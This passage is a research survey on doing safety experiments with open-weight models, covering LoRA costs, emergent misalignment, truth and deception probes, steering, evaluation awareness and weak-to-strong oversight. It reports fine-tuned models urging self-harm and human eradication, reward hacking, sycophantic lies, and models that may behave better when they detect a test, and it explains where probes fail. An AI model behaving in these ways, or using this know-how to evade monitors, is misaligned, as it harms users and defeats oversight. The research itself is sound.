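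Starting from a large released model shortens the extrapolation to frontier models and makes floor effects rarer, and the model has usually already been through post-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a release that let outsiders do safety research on a nearly frontier-level model. The difficulties are that memory runs out long before compute does and that outsiders know little about how the developer made the model.

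### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with the first publicly available closed model to reach it. The match for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 177 days. Several earlier flagship releases, starting with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, were two to six months behind when they came out.

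Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public benchmarks therefore probably understate the lag, and three months looks optimistic. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

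Few academic groups work with the best open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, while most of the open models in the fine-tuning studies below have 3 billion to 70 billion and are less capable.

### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, which means that training begins from exactly the original model. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

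LoRA saves only a modest amount of compute. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, counts the multiplications for an N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning needs N² to make a prediction, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and N² to work out how W should change, for a total of 3N². LoRA replaces the last N² with a few operations on the thin matrices, which brings the total to 2N² + 6Nr. In the example above, that is 67% of the compute for full fine-tuning.

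### Fitting a 70B model into memory

The saving in memory is much larger. Full fine-tuning with Adam typically takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. LoRA needs all of this only for the thin matrices. The frozen weights take two bytes each, or half a byte if the researcher rounds them to 4 bits.

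| What has to fit | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 70B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Frozen 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Frozen 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 35 GB |

In a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 70B, rank-16 LoRA additions to every matrix in its layers contain about 207 million numbers and take 3.3 GB with their gradients and running averages. Training also needs memory for the model's intermediate values, and the amount depends on text length and batch size. The typical academic machine has four 80 GB A100s, or 320 GB in total, which is enough to fine-tune a 70B model with LoRA at 16 bits but far too little for full fine-tuning. With 4-bit weights, a single 48 GB GPU is enough for LoRA, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the model slightly, so the comparison model needs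 the same rounding.

Mixture-of-experts models need far more memory than dense models that use the same compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the next token may go to different experts, and a batch of text soon uses nearly all of them, so the whole model has to stay in memory. At 4 bits, that takes 1,400 GB, or eighteen 80 GB A100s just to hold the weights before training begins. Smaller mixture-of-experts models can suit a small budget. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5 billion per token, so at 4 bits its weights fit on one A100, and it needs about as much compute as a 5B dense model.

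### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately each time. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning under two conditions.

One condition is that LoRA's additions cover every layer, especially the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and hold most of the model's parameters. LoRA applied only to the attention layers, as the original 2021 paper recommended, performed worse even with the same number of trained parameters.

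The other condition is that the dataset isn't too large for the additions to store. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, and text typically carries about one bit per token that the model can't already predict. By that estimate, the 207 million added parameters in the 70B example could memorise roughly 400 million tokens, far more than most safety experiments use. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. If each answer earns a single reward, it supplies about one bit, so 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 addition to an 8B model has 3 million parameters, and in these experiments rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result for training on human preferences.

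LoRA needs its own learning rate. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A poor choice can make LoRA look worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds for each method. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The learning rate alone could account for the 2-point gap between the methods.

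The best learning rate for LoRA isn't always ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the two rates were the same when LoRA's low-rank matrices were initialized and scaled differently. A researcher could then tune the learning rate with LoRA and use it for a single full fine-tuning run.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. If a study makes a claim about full fine-tuning that a developer might do, it is worth repeating the main comparison with full fine-tuning on a smaller model from the same family.

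### Renting the hardware

Hosted services remove the memory problem by keeping the large model on their own machines. Thinking Machines' Tinker trains LoRA adapters and charges by the token. The prices here come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Price per million training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 8B | $0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 5B | $0.74 |
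| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | $4.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B | 16B | $4.98 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | $32.00 |

Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would therefore cost $4.40 for Qwen3-8B and $320 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Evaluation can cost nearly as much. Generating ten 300-token answers to each of 3,200 questions takes 9.6 million tokens, which adds $240 at Kimi's price of $25 per million generated tokens.

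Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the GPUs directly for small models, but Huynh writes for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison. Grants can cover the cost. Thinking Machines offers research credits from $5,000 and $250 per student for teaching (*Tinker*). It also offers up to $50,000 for safety work on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*), enough for nearly 90 of the Kimi runs above with their evaluations.

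Relying on a service makes experiments harder to replicate. Tinker withdrew its Llama models and many of its Qwen3 models in June 2026. Anyone can still download the weights, but repeating an experiment with those models now requires another service or enough GPUs.

### Emergent misalignment across sizes and families

The best-known safety finding to spread through this kind of work is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and called for human eradication, in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked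 for their interesting answers, but in only 6% of its answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Later that year, Turner and colleagues used bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice instead of code. They produced the effect in models as small as 0.5B parameters, and also with a single rank-1 addition. This let a student with one GPU reproduce a result that had come from a closed model. Other groups have since found the effect in several more model families, so its existence is well established, but its trend with model size is not.

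*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with up to 671B parameters. Each open model was trained on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds, and the two versions' answers were compared on a ten-point alignment scale. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B scored significantly worse after training on insecure code with both seeds, while three other models did so with one seed. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 for models trained on insecure code and 0.90 for those trained on reckless medical advice.

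Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size in eight open-weight models from 4B to 70B. They fine-tuned each on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. The average was highest for the 14B Ministral 3, at 0.57, though that model also lost 6.7 points of general capability, which may explain part of the shift. Llama 3.3 70B came next at 0.31. Within families, size made little difference: 0.24 for Qwen3-8B and 0.20 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.22 for both the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. An earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite had found the opposite order in Qwen3 on medical data, with about 42% misaligned answers at 32B and at most 9%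 at 8B.

Part of the disagreement comes from the training data. Domingues and colleagues' models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that such code reliably causes misalignment only above 200B parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on medical advice, and all of them became significantly more misaligned. Model size may matter most when the training data is only distantly related to the misbehaviour.

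The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is still weak. Only a few models lie above it, two of them are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted total parameters rather than active ones. Counting active parameters would change the ranking, because DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion per token, fewer than the 70 billion of the dense Llama model.

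Misalignment also depends on how long each model trains. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance. A size sweep should therefore compare models at equal task performance, since larger models may be more misaligned only because they trained further past the point where they learned the task.

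Models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's questions. In the typical pair, at least one of the eight behaviours they measured differed by 0.28 on their scale.

### Whether the misaligned models share a circuit

If the same mechanism produced emergent misalignment in every model, experiments on small models would be better evidence about large ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for a shared mechanism in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they averaged the difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then moved the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model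 into the original and measured how far this pushed the original in that direction.

Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies, out of 368 candidates. With random rankings, even one shared head would have had a chance of about one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote its answers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
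|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, but what remains must come from elsewhere. The test also used only nine prompts. The three copies started from the same weights, so they may have inherited the heads they share. Nobody has yet shown that a 70B model, or a model from another family, relies on corresponding heads.

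### What outsiders don't know about a released model

Most developers publish the weights but little about the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Casper and colleagues found that developers often leave out how much data they filtered. Without this information, a researcher may credit fine-tuning with something the model had already learned. Thinking Machines ran its main maths experiments on Llama to avoid this problem, because Qwen's pretraining had included data chosen to improve maths.

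Missing information also makes null results hard to interpret. In Domingues and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, with an average shift of 0.001. Its developer's data or safety training may have made it robust. But the method may instead have had little effect on this model because only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and LoRA did not modify the main mechanism for combining tokens in the other 48.

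The unreleased stages of training probably also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, though they note that this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. With only the finished weights, a researcher can add a stage at the end of training but can't change an earlier one. Testing whether different pretraining data would prevent emergent misalignment requires a fully open model, and those are mostly smaller.

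### Artificial models and natural ones

Researchers call deliberately misaligned models "model organisms". Every example in their training data pushes them in the same direction, which can leave traces in their activations that misalignment from more varied training might not. In its call for safety proposals, Thinking Machines treats it as an open question whether ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally produce emergent misalignment. Some evidence suggests that deliberately harmful data isn't necessary. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, meaning to earn high scores without doing the intended task. One of these studies used a company's real training environments.

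The difference matters most for research on detection and repair. A monitoring method that misses the misalignment in a crude model organism is unlikely to do better on a subtler case. Even if it succeeds, it may be detecting the narrow training rather than the misalignment, so a stronger test is to mix the bad examples into a large amount of ordinary training data and check whether the method still works.

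## Probing and steering large open-weight models

A monitor for misalignment is often a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next). To build one, a researcher runs text through a language model, records its activations and fits the classifier to them. In steering, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Neither method trains the language model, so both take little compute even at 70 billion parameters.

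### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. For each statement, the researcher takes the activation h at one layer, for example at the last token. In Llama 3.3 70B, h contains 8,192 numbers. A linear probe turns them into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of 8,192 weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w·h + b comes to 2, for example, the probability is 0.88. Finding w and b is an ordinary logistic regression. With a label y of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, it minimises the average of

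ln(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this loss to train linear probes for deception, one at each of six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. A simpler method skips the regression and sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

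Running a model takes a third of the compute per token that training it does. Putting 8,800 statements of 20 tokens each through a 70B model takes 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the compute needed to train a 1B model on 20 tokens per parameter. Four A100s could do this in 20 seconds at their rated speed, and the regression runs on a laptop.

### How steering works

A steering vector v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that ask for flattery and prompts that ask for frankness:

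v = (average h on set A) − (average h on set B)

While the model writes its answer, the researcher replaces h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards set B. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that ten examples are enough to identify the direction. It also found that a hundred or more reduce the noise in v and allow a larger α before the text becomes incoherent. Generating and grading the answers takes more compute than finding the vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a second language model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the effect of steering is the average trait score with the vector minus the average without it.

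*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable than early results suggested and works better when the two sets of activations are well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no link between steering success and the size of the separation. Both could be right if success depends on the distance between the two sets' averages relative to the scatter within each set.

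### A truth probe on a 70B model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether Llama 3.3 70B represents truth in one way or several. They used another model to generate about 1,200 statements, half of them true, for each of four types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional. For a fifth type, ethical truth, they took 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

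They ran the statements through the model, recorded activations at every fifth layer and averaged them over the tokens. After comparing several kinds of probe, they chose logistic regression at layer 33 and evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation.

The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each type of truth, and a probe trained on one type also worked well on the other four. Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. On these lies, the probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations do contain a general truth direction, but training on ordinary facts doesn't find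 it.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so they tested whether adding truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

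Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. But the effects are small, and the general direction was partly a sycophancy direction, and sycophancy would lower scores on a factual quiz. The causal test used only the 8B model, so we don't know whether the 70B model uses these directions.

### Controls

As the sycophancy result shows, a probe needs testing on topics absent from its training data. It may also pick up on wording alone. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that a classifier that only counts words can predict the labels in many public safety datasets. The paper therefore uses pairs of texts that differ only in the detail that determines the label, such as a true sentence about someone's army service and a false copy that names the Marine Corps instead. Steering vectors also need testing in new contexts.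 *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that the traits were much weaker in summaries and emails than results on the original prompts had suggested.

Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe could do by chance. With 8,192 weights, a probe can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) shuffled the labels 500 times, refitted the probe each time and counted how often the AUROC reached the value obtained with the real labels. This control can't detect a shortcut in the data. If the true statements are longer than the false ones, shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so a probe that relies on length still scores well above the shuffled ones.

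For steering, the matching control is a different vector of the same length, since adding any large vector may change the output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why a random vector isn't enough. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the effect wasn't specific to the intended vector, which scored 0.54, while three vectors built from other structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector scored only 0.18, so using it as the sole control would have made the effect look specific.

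Steering can also raise a trait score by damaging the model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that beyond a moderate strength, steering noticeably reduced fluency and the ability to follow instructions. Methods should therefore be compared at equal coherence, though their ranking can depend on the level chosen. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a difference-of-means vector for Qwen2.5 7B reached an average trait score of 74.8 at a coherence of 80, ahead of an optimised vector at 70.9. At the level of coherence that prompting for the trait achieves, the optimised vector led by 52.3 to 34.8. It is also worth checking how steering changes accuracy on unrelated tasks, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) does with standard benchmarks, including GSM8K's maths problems.

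### What changes with model size

The most thorough cross-size evidence on probes is in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, whose main experiments cover 20 base models with up to 72 billion parameters. It measures error as 1 − AUROC. On true and false statements, with a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 for the 72B model. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the fitted law is

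E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

A model ten times larger thus has about 60% as much error. The slope varies a lot between model families. A tenfold increase in size would leave 40% of the error in Qwen3.5 but 79% in Ministral 3.

Larger models also need fewer labels. For D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. By this formula, the gap in error between the 0.5B and 72B models is 0.26 with 1,000 labels but only 0.12 with a million. A size sweep with few labels therefore makes the benefit of scale look much larger than one with many, and the label count has to be part of the result.

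When fitted to the smaller models in a family, the law predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit did so in 54%. The law probably also applies after post-training, since the exponent was 0.30 for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and 0.27 for the base models with the same number of labels. But the law predicts that error approaches zero as models grow, which can't happen if some labels are wrong. It is therefore safer for predicting the next size up than for a model a hundred times larger.

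*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) tested whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during it. The researchers reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. The study took about 30 hours on H200 GPUs. They excluded Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern, partly because they suspected those models had seen the test questions in training.

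*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. In these results for two families, depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The final column gives the model's accuracy when asked directly whether a prompt was a test.

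| Model | Probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |

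With 400 test prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the drop from Qwen2.5 3B to 7B is probably real. These results rule out a power law that holds in every model family, but they don't rule out one within the Gemma 3 models that Chaudhary and colleagues used.

Neither study establishes how test awareness itself changes with model size. Both built the probe from multiple-choice questions about being tested and applied it to realistic prompts, so a low score could mean that the probe direction transferred badly. Both also reported the score from the layer that did best on the test data, which inflates every score and may inflate it more in models with more layers. In a sweep across model sizes, a researcher who kept the layer that worked best at 3B would miss the strongest signal at 32B, so researchers need to choose the layer separately for each model, using data outside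 the test set.

Deception probes can fail completely on small models. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes meant to distinguish deceptive from honest model-written arguments were at chance on 1.5B models, reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7B, and exceeded 90% on versions trained for reasoning. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found a consistent truth direction only in some models, depending on their capability. In Ying and colleagues' study, post-training mattered more than size. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

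There is less evidence on how steering changes with model size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counted 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in Pythia 160M and 9 of 23 in Pythia 6.9B, with the count levelling off from 2.8B. The average effect grew about 3.4-fold. Large models may also correct themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted its answer in 3.8% of cases while the steering was still active, and that smaller models did so less often. At that rate, self-correction hardly affects an average steering score, but researchers extrapolating to larger models should check whether it becomes more common.

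### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Deliberately misaligned models are a common test for probes and other detectors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that such models can be much too easy to detect. The study covered 33 finetuned models, built from seven models of 1B to 32B parameters. Some had learned false facts, some showed emergent misalignment, and others had learned to hide a word or to prefer cats.

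They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each altered model and its original, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated δ into words, 20 to 80% of the top words at the most informative position were relevant to that subject. They also used δ as a steering vector on a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

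To measure how much δ reveals, Minder and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. With these results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of them. An agent with fifty questions but no access to activations did so for 39%.

The likely cause is overfitting to something that every training example shares. When the researchers replaced the activations along δ with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

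To check whether a detector is responding only to such traces, a researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the model on sound advice about the same subject. If the detector flags both copies, it isn't detecting misalignment. Minder and colleagues also tested how much unrelated text it takes to hide the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. However, the mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, so researchers need to check that the behaviour is still there before interpreting a detector's failure.

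### Shared access to model internals

A group without enough GPUs to hold a large model can sometimes use a shared copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely for free. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Researchers write an experiment in NNsight, an extension of the PyTorch library. NNsight converts the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on the shared model.

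A researcher can develop an experiment on a small model locally and run the same code on a large one remotely, which suits multi-scale work. NDIF's *The Fabric* says some requests take only a fraction of a second. NDIF limits the publicly funded hardware to research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run NNsight on their own machines.

NDIF is now open for use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16-bit weights alone would need eleven 80 GB A100s, and offers to load other models and checkpoints on request. NDIF is a good way to extend a sweep to several hundred billion parameters, but it doesn't guarantee access to the newest open models. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters.

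Most large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which are often so big that researchers must split them across several machines. Many interpretability tools can't handle this. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from a UK government code repository, was built for such models. In its developers' test, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations in under five minutes. The test used Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. That is only about 1.2 GPU-hours, so the harder part for an academic group is getting 16 connected GPUs at once. The developers also mention work by Read and colleagues that found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models, so some questions can't be studied on a small model.

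vLLM-Lens currently reads and steers only the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. It doesn't show what happens inside individual experts. Steering can also change which experts process a token, because the model chooses them from the same activations. The effect may then jump as α increases, so a researcher should test several strengths and record the choice of experts where the software allows it.

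Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to place on a size trend, because it is unclear whether to use the total or the active parameter count. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, five such models had probe errors similar to those of dense models sized between the two counts, closer to the total. Until there is evidence from more models, researchers can plot their results against each count to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

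## Small experiments that preserve a gap in capability

Developers train today's assistants largely on human feedback, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. A much more capable system might write a million lines of code that no reviewer could follow. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight. They can study it using two small models of unequal ability as stand-ins for the supervisor and the system, if the results depend much more on the gap between the models than on how capable either one is. They then don't need to know exactly where a model falls on a size trend.

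### Sandwiching

The idea grew out of a 2021 proposal by Cotra called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The experts' grades show whether the supervision worked, which would be harder to check if the model were more capable than every expert.

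*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a 52B-parameter assistant but couldn't retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were MMLU's exam questions and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. QuALITY had a five-minute limit so that nobody could finish the story.

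| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone, but well short of the experts. They were also overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the participants' answers on MMLU, answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

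The study had only five participants per task, and the analysis excluded one from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. A real supervisor would not get this feedback, and a large part of the problem is deciding when to trust a method without it.

### Replacing the people with a small model

Human participants make experiments slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced them with a small model, so that the whole experiment consists of three rounds of fine-tuning:

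1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label a new set of examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's imperfect labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

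A student can outperform its supervisor, possibly because it already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. The labels then only need to identify the task, and the supervisor's particular mistakes may be harder to learn than the task itself.

Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to ten-million-fold. On 22 language datasets, PGR was above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it could exceed 0.4 when the gap was small but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. The third task, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, is the closest of the three to how developers align models. On that task, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

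As the student grew, PGR rose on the language tasks and fell on chess. A researcher therefore can't use a result from one pair of models to predict what would happen across a wider gap.

Plain fine-tuning can be improved on. Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which in its simplest form trains the student towards a mixture of two labels:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own current answer

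The extra term rewards the student for keeping its own answer, rounded to yes or no, when that answer differs from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Training through intermediate models, with each one labelling data for the next size up, helped on chess but brought only small gains on language tasks and none on the preference task.

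### Choosing the pair of models

PGR is very noisy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, because that gap is its denominator. An error of 1 point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.25 if the gap is 4 points, but by only 0.05 if the gap is 20 points.

An error of 1 point is common, since an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 test questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. To reduce the standard error this causes in PGR to 0.05, a researcher would need about 2,100 questions with a 20-point gap but 52,500 with a 4-point gap. The supervisor and ceiling scores have errors too, although testing all three models on the same questions cancels some of the noise. Papers should report the three scores along with the ratio, since a PGR of 0.5 could mean a gain of ten points or of two.

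The studies in this section suggest some further rules for choosing and training a pair:

- The supervisor should clearly beat chance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the supervisor must itself generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.
- The ceiling should be far above the supervisor, probably by ten points or more, but short of a perfect score.
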